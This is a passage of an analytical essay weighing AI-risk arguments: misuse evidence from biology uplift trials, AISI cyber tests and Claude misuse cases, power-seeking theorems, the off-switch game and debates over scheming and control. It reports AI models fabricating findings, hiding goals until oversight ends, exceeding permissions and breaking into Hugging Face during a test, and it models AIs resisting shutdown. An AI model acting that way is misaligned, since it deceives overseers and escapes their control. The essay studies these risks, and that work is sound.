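Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran an experiment that can help estimate the multiplier. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

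For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had safety training and four hours of practice with language models, but no lessons in laboratory technique. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were off. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who judged each task did not know which group a participant was in.

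The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without. Nine successes in total were too few to measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with language models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

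The partial results slightly favour the model group. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the model group than in the other group reached the step. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it should count for less than the outcome they registered.

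In the invented example, a multiplier of 1.4 would mean 1.4 harmful successes a year without safeguards, rather than 3. Even that comparison favors the argument from misuse, because finishing a laboratory exercise is only part of carrying out an attack.

The participants' experience suggests why the models helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. The models often gave wrong answers in the task that required them to analyse genetic sequences, and users came to think less of the models' help over the weeks. These findings fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a lack of information is seldom what stops a would-be bioterrorist.

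But the trial tested novices with models that are now more than a year old. Bengio and colleagues say that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Anthropic now says that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can't give the same assurance about its current ones. The trial is good evidence that, in mid-2025, access to a chatbot did not give beginners a virologist's skills, but we can't infer from it what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

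### Tests of hacking ability

In hacking, a model can do the whole job itself, so a user's lack of laboratory skill is no obstacle. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how capable models are at this by giving them problems in finding and exploiting security flaws. It rates each problem by how long a human expert would need to solve it.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, tracks the length of problem that the best models solve 80% of the time. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether they mark the start of a faster trend. The two models solved nearly all of AISI's longest problems, and only six of its problems take an expert eight hours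 or more, so the tests can no longer measure such models well.

AISI also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks where a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

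Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that an earlier version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step attack. A later version of the same model succeeded on "Cooling Tower", so a single test of a model can go out of date even if no new product is released.

These results show more ability than the biology trial did, but the conditions were easier than those of a real attack. The networks were small and had no active defences, and the model started inside them. AISI says its evidence doesn't show how well the models would do against defended systems, and it is building ranges with active defences to find out. It also thinks the models can do more than their results on its problem set suggest, because it limits how much text they can process on each problem.

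In the worked example's terms, AISI measured capability, not the multiplier. Skilled criminals could already attack a small undefended network, but AI may increase the number of people who can, since a model that plans and carries out the attack makes up for skills its user lacks. That makes Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 judgement about software flaws a poor guide to the present. They anticipated something like this, and wanted testers to give early warning if AI became able to automate a whole cyberattack.

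### Reported misuse of Claude

AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) covers a spying campaign against about 30 companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers lied about who they were and what the work was for, and Claude had no way to check. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, which probably made it less useful to the spies.

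In a more recent case, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a group of engineers in northern Yemen had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. One of their projects was a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Gulf News' *Yemen weapons cell used Claude to develop missile software* reports that nobody has independently verified the weapons' specifications and capabilities, and that Anthropic did not link the group to a specific organisation. According to Zee News' *Inside the Anthropic report*, the details point to the Houthis, the Iran-aligned movement in Yemen.

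The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test seems to have failed. Within hours, its members returned to Claude to find out why. JNS's *Anthropic reveals Yemenis vibecoding ballistic missile guidance* quotes the company as saying it has no evidence that they "succeeded in fielding an operational device".

The case supports the second and third steps of the argument. A group that wanted weapons used a commercial model to work on them. Zee News reports that the safeguards blocked many requests but let others through, partly because no single conversation necessarily revealed the purpose of the work. Anthropic had similar trouble with a network that bought goods for Russian government and defence customers, where each request was an ordinary commercial enquiry.

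The case is weaker evidence that capability leads to more harm. JNS quotes Anthropic as saying that the group used Claude "in place of human software engineers", but nobody outside the group knows whether it could have found engineers, or how much later it would have reached the same point without Claude. Gulf News reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Reuters that the models would have been noticeably worse at improving missile software a year earlier. If he is right, capability mattered here, but this is an expert's judgement without a comparison group to support it.

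Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. A ban can stop further help, but it can't take back what a user has already received. Readers also can't infer from such cases how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones it had found.

### When defenders have the same tools

The argument from misuse is incomplete because it leaves out what defenders gain from powerful AI. AISI notes that people who defend computer systems report significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. After the 2025 spying campaign, Anthropic defended its decision to keep building powerful models by pointing out that the same abilities help security staff detect and prepare for attacks, according to AFP. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument because it sells its models to both attackers and defenders,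 but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Suppose defenders in the worked example use the model to halve the success rate of every attempt. The 3 harmful successes without safeguards become 1.5, and the 1.2 with safeguards become 0.6, which is fewer than before the model existed. So more capability can reduce harm even if some attackers get all the help they want.

Whether this happens depends on who adapts faster. Anthropic describes an espionage group, apparently linked to the Russian state, that automated the repair of its tools. Whenever security software recognised a tool, AI agents altered it until the software no longer recognised it. Each new detection used to cost attackers time and money, but Anthropic argues that AI has, "at least in theory", "inverted the cost back onto defenders". If such automated repair becomes common, it is a serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal,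 because email scanners also work by recognising attacks. They also admit that defences outside the model burden everyone else. For instance, people can no longer trust a video just because it looks real.

The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs from field to field. A software company can search its own code for flaws before attackers see it, and when it finds one it can send a fix to every customer, although some will be slow to install it. Defenders are worse off in biology, because knowing how someone could make a virus worse doesn't produce a vaccine or get it to people. Missile guidance has no equivalent of a software patch. The argument from misuse is therefore more convincing for weapons than for hacking, even though there is better evidence of what models can do in hacking.

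### How much time safeguards on closed models buy

A safeguard works only on people who use the model it protects. In one case from Anthropic's report, a platform for life scientists used a competitor's more permissive model for the questions Claude would refuse. Open-weight models make such a switch easier to sustain, because no company can ban their users.

These models are somewhat behind the best closed models, whose weights the developers keep to themselves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares the two on an index that combines many tests. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026; an earlier estimate was three months. The gap may be wider for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports an October finding that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks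 scored as well as closed models had six or seven months earlier.

This lag makes the safeguards prevent much less harm in the worked example. With safeguards that stop 90% of the added successes, the yearly total was 1.2. But suppose an equally capable open-weight model with no effective safeguards appears after four months, and every attacker switches to it. The first four months then bring 0.4 harmful successes and the other eight bring 2, for a yearly total of 2.4. The safeguards prevent 0.6 successes instead of 1.8. With a lag of six months, the total would be 2.1.

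Those assumptions are pessimistic. Some attackers won't switch, and the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. A model can match another on Epoch's index and still be worse at the task a criminal has in mind. The lag could also grow if companies that publish their weights withheld those of their most capable models. But as long as the lag stays at a few months, even an excellent safeguard on a closed model mainly delays misuse. A rule that only required OpenAI or Anthropic to guard their own models would also mainly delay it, as would a national rule on training if developers abroad kept publishing comparable weights.

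The delay is more useful in some fields than in others. AISI describes the present as "a critical window to build resilience" against cyberattacks, because access to the abilities that companies now control may spread. A software company with early access to a strong model can find and fix many flaws in its own software in four months. Four months is much less useful against a new pathogen, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer.

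## Judging the argument that capable AI can pursue the wrong ends

Even if nobody misused it, a capable AI system might do harm because it was pursuing the wrong goal. The argument for this has three premises: people find it hard to say exactly what they want, training may instil a different goal from the one they intended, and nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown. A capable system with a wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist correction, and its capability would help it succeed.

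### How a small error could become dangerous

Experiments support the two opening observations, though mostly in simple systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects several examples, although he rejects the wider argument. In one, designers rewarded an agent for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. The designers of another system wanted it to stack a red brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top, so it turned the red brick upright and let go. In both cases, the designers rewarded a stand-in for what they wanted, a mistake that researchers call *reward mis-specification*.

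A well-chosen reward doesn't rule out errors either. One agent learned in training to open chests with keys, but it also learned to pursue the keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Like the agent that ran to the coin's old spot, it had learned a goal that worked in training but failed elsewhere, which researchers call *goal misgeneralization*.

Hoarding keys is harmless in itself. The argument that such errors could lead to catastrophe relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will find the same few things useful. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation is one of them. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) summarise his point that a robot may not care whether it lives or dies, but must still avoid death if death would keep it from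 its goal. They also quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Omohundro also expected such agents to protect their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom added the pursuit of better technology to the list. He also argued that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, which he called the *orthogonality thesis*. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he combined the two ideas, arguing that an AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would have a reason to gather unlimited resources and remove anyone who might interfere. Bostrom thought this outlined an argument that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence, though he marked most of his claims as speculative.

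*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that developers would notice a wrong goal during testing. A system that had such a goal and understood its situation would behave well for as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Rewards for this good behaviour would strengthen the wrong goal behind it. Once the system recognised that training was over, it would seek power more openly. The paper presents the final stage, in which such systems gain enough power to threaten humanity, as speculation.

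### A theorem about keeping options open

For years people argued about instrumental convergence with thought experiments. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave it a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between states of the world, each with a reward, and follows an *optimal policy*, a plan that collects as much reward as possible over time. They asked which moves would be optimal under most of the ways rewards could be assigned to those states.

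Suppose an agent must choose between two paths. One leads to shutdown, which is permanent. The other leads to a hub, from which the agent can move to state A, B or C and stay there. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. If the rewards of the four end states are drawn independently from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best, so going to the hub is optimal with probability 3/4. The agent usually avoids shutdown because three of the four end states are on the other path, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

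Turner and colleagues don't need to assume a particular distribution. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The highest reward falls on shutdown in 6 of these and on A, B or C in the other 18. Turner and colleagues are counting rearrangements like these when they say that "most" reward functions favour an action. With *n* end states beyond the hub, the share that favours the hub is *n*/(*n* + 1), so 99 end states would raise it to 99%.

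The video game Pac-Man is a larger example. A player who dies reaches a single "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real score. The result requires an agent that looks ahead. An agent that cared only about its next step would compare shutdown with the hub and choose each about half the time.

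Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as the agent's average ability, from that state, to achieve whatever goal it might turn out to have:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in that state. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and E is an average over possible reward functions. If rewards range evenly from 0 to 1, the hub has a power of 0.75, the average of the best of three draws, and shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average of a single draw.

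Power in this sense is very different from power over people. Thorstad points out that an agent could want such power in order to save whales. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that power-seeking agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense, and they conceded that they didn't formally understand whether or when such agents would take power from others.

They also assumed that the agent always finds the best plan, which real systems don't. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) removed that assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They proved that similar tendencies arise for a range of ways of making decisions, some far from optimal, if the decision-maker is *retargetable*, meaning roughly that changing its goal can change what it chooses. So the objection that real systems are imperfect doesn't weaken the theorem much, and the assumption about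 where goals come from is a bigger problem.

### When training does not draw goals evenly

Developers reward some behaviour and penalise other behaviour rather than picking goals at random, and this changes the odds. In the following variations on the fork, the rewards of A, B and C still range evenly from 0 to 1, and only the reward of shutdown changes.

| Effect of training (all figures invented) | Range of the reward for shutdown | Chance that the hub is optimal |
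|---|---|---|
| None in particular | 0 to 1 | 75% |
| The agent comes to value shutdown more | 0 to 2 | 37.5% |
| The agent comes to value shutdown less | 0 to 0.5 | 97% |

The layout of the fork is the same in every row, so no one can predict what a trained agent will do from the layout alone. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They wrote that people who know nothing else about an agent's rewards should expect those rewards to favour seeking power, but that in practice designers try to specify good rewards, which may be hard.

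Thorstad objects to the way the argument counts states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does something like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland had 12 end states, the best of the 15 would lie beyond the hub only 3 times in 15, so by the same reasoning 80% of agents would choose Dreamland. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then the danger would be easy to remedy. Or they could reply that an intelligent agent would treat the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad finds this plausible, but it means that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will want. His objection seems right, because the 3/4 in the example depends on the choice to count A, B and C as three outcomes and shutdown as one.

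He also doubts that we can learn much about an actual agent by imagining its goals rearranged. If a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, it isn't a matter of luck that he doesn't rob her. Those two numbers could in principle have been swapped, and there are many more crimes he could commit against her than ways to help her, but his upbringing and capacity to learn made the swapped values unlikely.

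Turner later came to a similar view of his own work. He now calls his two papers irrelevant counting arguments and regrets the thousands of hours he spent on theorems about power-seeking. He thinks the field misread what reward does. He argues that reward in modern training controls how strongly each example changes the network, and that nothing guarantees the finished system will seek reward. He does not claim that making AI safe is easy, and he still worries about people who build autonomous agents and give them large projects. His criticism covers models trained mainly on text and then lightly refined with human feedback. He expressly excludes systems trained to act autonomously, which now include some of the most important commercial ones.

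Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to extend the theorem to trained agents. They consider every goal that would have produced the agent's behaviour in training. In the coin game, for example, "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can choose to shut down. The agent never visited the states ahead during training, so swapping the rewards of those states doesn't change how it would have behaved in training. Swapping the reward of shutdown with that of a state the agent can keep returning to can therefore turn a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on.

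If there are *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With three states, that is again 3/4. This is partly because the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but can receive the reward for another state repeatedly. If the reward at each step counts for 90% as much as at the step before, an agent that stays in one state forever collects ten times the reward for a single visit.

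Krakovna and Kramar state their assumptions openly. The agent must learn a goal, all rewards must be zero or more, and the agent must care a good deal about the future. The new situation must not lead back to any state the agent saw in training. Most importantly, training must pick at random from the goals that fit. Their proof also treats shutdown as something the agent never met in training, so it doesn't cover a developer who trains a model to accept shutdown in many different settings. The result is a fair warning about situations that nobody trained for, but the 3/4 figure depends on the assumption that training picks a goal at random.

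### The dispute over counting arguments

A short essay, *counting arguments in ai safety*, sets out the general pattern. If we draw from a space that holds many more Xs than Ys, we will probably get an X, "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". For AI, the Xs are goals that are bad for people and the Ys are the few goals that are good for them.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same pattern of reasoning leads to an obviously false conclusion. They were writing about *scheming*, in which an AI hides its real aims while it plans to gain power. The researcher Joe Carlsmith had argued that a schemer can have many different goals and still earn high reward in training, while a system that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific ones. On this argument, there are more ways to be a schemer, so other things being equal, we should expect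 training to produce one.

Belrose and Pope compare this with a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. It is trained on only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs, yet it gets new pairs right. A counting argument would predict that the network would memorise its examples and fail on new ones, because almost every function that gets those 992 right gives nonsense for the rest. Training strongly favours some functions over others, so the number of functions of each kind is a poor guide to which one will come out.

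Some defenders answered that we should count settings of the weights instead of functions, because far more settings may produce one function than another. That is a better method in principle, but nobody understands the space of settings well enough to do this count for a frontier model, so for now it can't support a confident prediction either way.

Belrose and Pope are right that a bare count is nearly worthless as evidence, but their example doesn't show that training picks the goal its designers intended. A network that learns to add has found the one rule its designers wanted, and they can check any answer. The agent in the coin game also learned a simple rule that worked in new levels, but it was the wrong rule. Even if training reliably favours simple and general patterns, sometimes one that nobody wanted fits the examples just as well. Experiments are needed to find out how often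 this happens with large models.

### The off switch and the unsure machine

Arguments about shutdown often assume that a machine is certain of its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dropped that assumption in their *off-switch game*. In the game, a robot has a plan that is worth some amount *U* to a person. The robot is designed to do what is good for the person but is uncertain of *U*. It can act at once, which bypasses the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or press the switch.

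If the person always knows what is good for her, she lets the plan go ahead when *U* is above zero and stops it when *U* is below zero. Waiting is then worth E[max(*U*, 0)], the average of *U* with every loss replaced by zero, while acting at once is worth E[*U*]. Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the robot assigns a 90% chance to the plan being worth +10 and a 10% chance to it being worth −20. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If it waits, the person will block the plan if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot leaves the off switch alone because the person has information that it lacks.

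If the person makes the wrong choice 30% of the time, she lets a good plan through only 70% of the time, which adds 6.3, and lets a bad plan through 30% of the time, which subtracts 0.6. Waiting is then worth 5.7, and the robot does better by acting. The result also depends heavily on how sure the robot is.

| | Robot 90% sure the plan is good | Robot 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 7 | 9.7 |
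| Wait, and the person never errs | 9 | 9.9 |
| Wait, and the person errs 30% of the time | 5.7 | 6.87 |
| Error rate above which acting is better | about 18% | about 2% |

The robot is no more capable in the third row of figures than in the second, yet it stops deferring because the person is less reliable. So resistance to correction depends on how designers build the machine and how well people supervise it, not on capability alone. Capability can still matter indirectly, because a machine that predicts results better than its supervisor will often be more certain of its plans. The last column shows that a nearly certain machine stops deferring even when the person makes few errors.

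Overriding a person isn't always bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch. The danger is a machine that is more confident than it should be. Designers can't solve this by making the machine as unsure as possible, because a machine with no idea what people want is useless. The loss of value also grows when the machine has more actions to choose from, so deference may sacrifice the most value in the most general systems.

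The original calculations of human error used convenient assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. The result is more general, but other limits remain. For example, the person's decision is still the robot's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide.

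The other, more serious limit is that the game assumes the robot's goal is to achieve what the person wants, and misgeneralization puts that in doubt. A robot with a fixed goal of its own would learn nothing from the person's choice, so waiting for the person to decide could never serve that goal better than acting and might serve it worse. The game proves that a very capable machine could have a reason to accept correction, but it doesn't show how to train a frontier model to be that kind of machine.

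### Whether a useful thing is a thing an agent will pursue

Several philosophers accept that power would help most agents but deny that most agents would therefore seek it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and might fail. A superintelligent AI that wants to bring someone a quart of milk as fast as possible has no reason to develop new technology first, since that would delay the delivery.

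Gallow uses decision theory to test instrumental convergence. He imagines an ideally rational agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether it is more likely than chance (1/*n* for each of *n* options) to choose certain kinds of action. He finds that it favours choices that leave less to luck, choices that preserve its present desires and choices that give it more options later. He finds no general tendency to pursue survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. He therefore thinks that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

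Even the tendency to preserve desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that an agent can be perfectly rational in choosing means to its goals without trying to keep those goals.

Thorstad adds that it matters how strongly AI systems would want power. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power so strongly, and care so little about everything else, that they would disempower everyone to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also see some force in this objection and compare AI systems with nation states. A state may seek power without destroying all its rivals, partly because it may care at least modestly about the people in those rival states.

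*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the shutdown argument against Gallow by replying that we don't need to draw desires at random. If a goal takes time to achieve, an early shutdown makes success less likely simply because of what the goal is. This seems correct for the systems companies want to sell, which do long tasks for customers. But the paper concedes that knowing the direction of a motive without its strength gives "an incentive, not a prediction". An agent that has to finish a report by Friday has a reason to keep running only until then, and that reason may be very weak compared with everything else it has learned.

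*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but argues that it has limited use in predicting behaviour. It expects the predictions to be more reliable if future agents have a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. That fits Gallow's point about tradeoffs. Most people wouldn't work their whole lives for a billion dollars, but many more would accept the money if they had to give up nothing and take no risk. A weak reason to seek power may therefore matter more in a system that could take power easily, in which case capability would contribute to the danger after all.

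Thorstad also thinks the worry about badly stated goals is out of date. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad described this case to GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, and it rejected the idea for the right moral reasons. Language models understand instructions much better than the agent with the bucket did, but a model may understand a rule and still not follow it. What a model writes about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it will do during a long task, and GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond its permissions in OpenAI's tests.

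### The claim that intelligence brings no drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have long argued that fear of AI takeover confuses intelligence with human nature. They say people compete for status and territory because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and a machine has no such history. Turner and colleagues list both among those who attribute this fear to anthropomorphism, the habit of treating other things as human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 2015 interview with LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, for the related view that an AI won't resist shutdown unless someone programs it to protect itself.

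This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence automatically produces ambition, but it doesn't address the argument from instrumental convergence, which Carlsmith explains in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). According to that argument, power is useful for pursuing objectives, so a system with a bad objective has an incentive to seek it. This doesn't rely on an analogy with human ambition. The agent at the fork had no instincts, yet it avoided shutdown three times out of four.

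Carlsmith thinks there is a better version of the objection. Evolution often rewarded the pursuit of power, and nobody was trying to prevent it. AI developers can try, and it may not be very hard to train capable systems not to seek power in unintended ways. He still expects that, by default, systems that plan strategically towards bad objectives will behave in ways that reflect incentives to seek power. Pinker and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't produce a desire for power, but this leaves open which desires training produces.

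### Yudkowsky and Soares on capability and danger

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that useful capability and danger can't be separated once AI is powerful enough. Their example in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is an AI whose only job is to persuade politicians. The politicians would know its reputation and be on guard, so it would have to plan around many possible reactions. The same planning skill would help it get around its own operators.

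They ask how an AI could be superhuman in the ways its makers want without being "smart enough to notice" that escaping control would serve its goals. They see a similar problem with an AI that designs technology to stop the spread of dangerous AI, because people would struggle to tell whether its blueprints were safe to build. Narrow systems are safer but have less impact. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in the 1990s, had little effect on the economy, while ChatGPT's generality led people to expect a great deal from AI.

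If this is right, rules that only restrict what people use an AI for would miss the main danger, because the AI would have the dangerous ability even when given a modest job. It is very plausible that an AI able to plan around wary politicians could also notice that its operators stand in its way. But the capability to notice an opportunity doesn't imply a propensity to take it. In the off-switch game, the robot knows it could disable the switch but leaves it alone because it expects a better result for the person.

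Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a further premise, that current training methods will produce goals very different from human ones. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply to their book, says that they support this mainly by an analogy with evolution and offer no theory that data could test. The criticism is fair, though limited. The coin and key experiments are some evidence that training can instil the wrong goal, but they don't show that a large model's goals would be alien in the way the book describes, or that it would pursue them at any cost. The critics Thorstad, Belrose and Pope mostly show that particular arguments for catastrophe fail, but none of them shows that a system much more capable than today's would be safe.

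### Which reading the argument can support

The argument that capable AI can pursue the wrong ends gives solid support to the view that powerful AI is dangerous by its nature. It describes a realistic way for AI to cause serious harm even if no one intends it, and small experiments have reproduced the first part of that process.

The argument supports the default reading only for systems that plan far ahead, pursue goals that more time and resources would serve, have had no training that reliably taught them to accept correction, and are capable enough to make resistance worthwhile. Companies are deliberately building systems that plan further ahead, so the first condition is becoming easier to meet. The condition about training is the one in dispute, and theorems can't settle it because each depends on an assumption about how training determines a system's goals.

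The argument doesn't show that powerful AI is necessarily dangerous. That would require a proof that no method could ever produce a very capable system that accepts correction, and the off-switch game describes such a system, at least in theory. Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer such a proof. They write that they see no game-changing uses of AI that "require no alignment breakthroughs", which leaves open that a breakthrough could make such uses safe.

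## Judging the reply that safety is a matter of engineering

Someone can accept that a capable AI system is hazardous but deny that it must be a serious risk. An airliner carries tonnes of fuel and flies so high that a fall would kill everyone on board, and a nuclear reactor produces enough heat to melt its own core. Both are usually low-risk because engineers design them with failure in mind, test them, monitor them in service and change them after accidents. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system of machines, operators and rules, and AI needs the same kind of work.

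### How hazardous machines come to run at low risk

Much of what makes flying safe lies outside the aircraft. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, notes that America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new aeroplane before it flies, and that other rules cover who may fly it, how to maintain it, how passengers should behave and where it can land. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants FAA-style inspections of AI models before companies release them.

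Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, set out a theory behind this approach in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats safety as a property that emerges from the way parts interact, so it can't be found by inspecting one part, and a system can fail even when every part meets its specification. One of her examples is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe lost in 1999. When its legs unfolded, their sensors probably gave a brief false signal, which the software registered as touchdown. It then shut off the engines while the probe was still about 40 metres up.

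Leveson treats an accident as a failure of the controls that should keep a system within safe limits. An analyst therefore asks which actions would be unsafe and what could lead a controller to take them. The controller may be a pilot, a program, a manager or a regulator, and a common cause of unsafe actions is an inaccurate picture of the system being controlled.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the older engineering tradition *downstream* safety, because it judges a product in the place where people will use it. In their example, the risks of a humanoid robot and the best controls for them depend on where it works. In a care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so designers should limit its force. In a factory the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, who need a reliable way to switch off its autonomy before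 they start work.

Downstream engineers have well-tried ways to look for such risks. They may start from a hazard, such as a syringe pump that gives the wrong dose, and work back to possible causes, such as a sticking valve, or start from the valve and work forward to its possible effects. They then design the system so that no single failure can cause the hazard.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this way of thinking to advanced AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

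Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on a distinction between *capability* and *power*, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable. But they think humans would lose control only if capable systems gained a great deal of power and then used it against people. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can stop AI from gaining that power, so they try to align its goals to keep it from using the power against people. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is more promising to keep AI from gaining so much power.

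Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. It can give the agent access to the payment system and nothing else, which security engineers call *least privilege*. A "circuit breaker" can stop all payments once the daily total passes a set amount. A simpler program can check each payee against a list, and a one-day delay can leave time to cancel a payment. None of these measures requires knowing the agent's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor are less keen on having a person approve every action, because that person may start approving actions without checking them, or the company may lose out to a rival with a faster and less safe system.

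In a September 2025 guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They argue that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design.

That is convincing for some kinds of power. Becoming a better programmer doesn't give someone the legal authority to sign contracts. It is much less convincing for access to computers, because an agent that is good at hacking can turn that capability into power without anyone's permission. OpenAI's agents did this on a small scale in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face during a test, although OpenAI was running them with few safeguards. The payment agent's limits would hold only if it couldn't break into the program that enforces them.

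Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI, and they say that control is much more tractable if this is true. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects to another step in their reasoning. She writes that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but that it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

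Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as evidence that safety and commercial success can go together. Waymo was known for caution and had the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety helped to cause these results, which is plausible, but they are comparing only a handful of companies in an industry where crashes are visible and regulators can take a company's cars off the road. In the steamboat, mining and meatpacking industries, which they also discuss, companies cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the costs.

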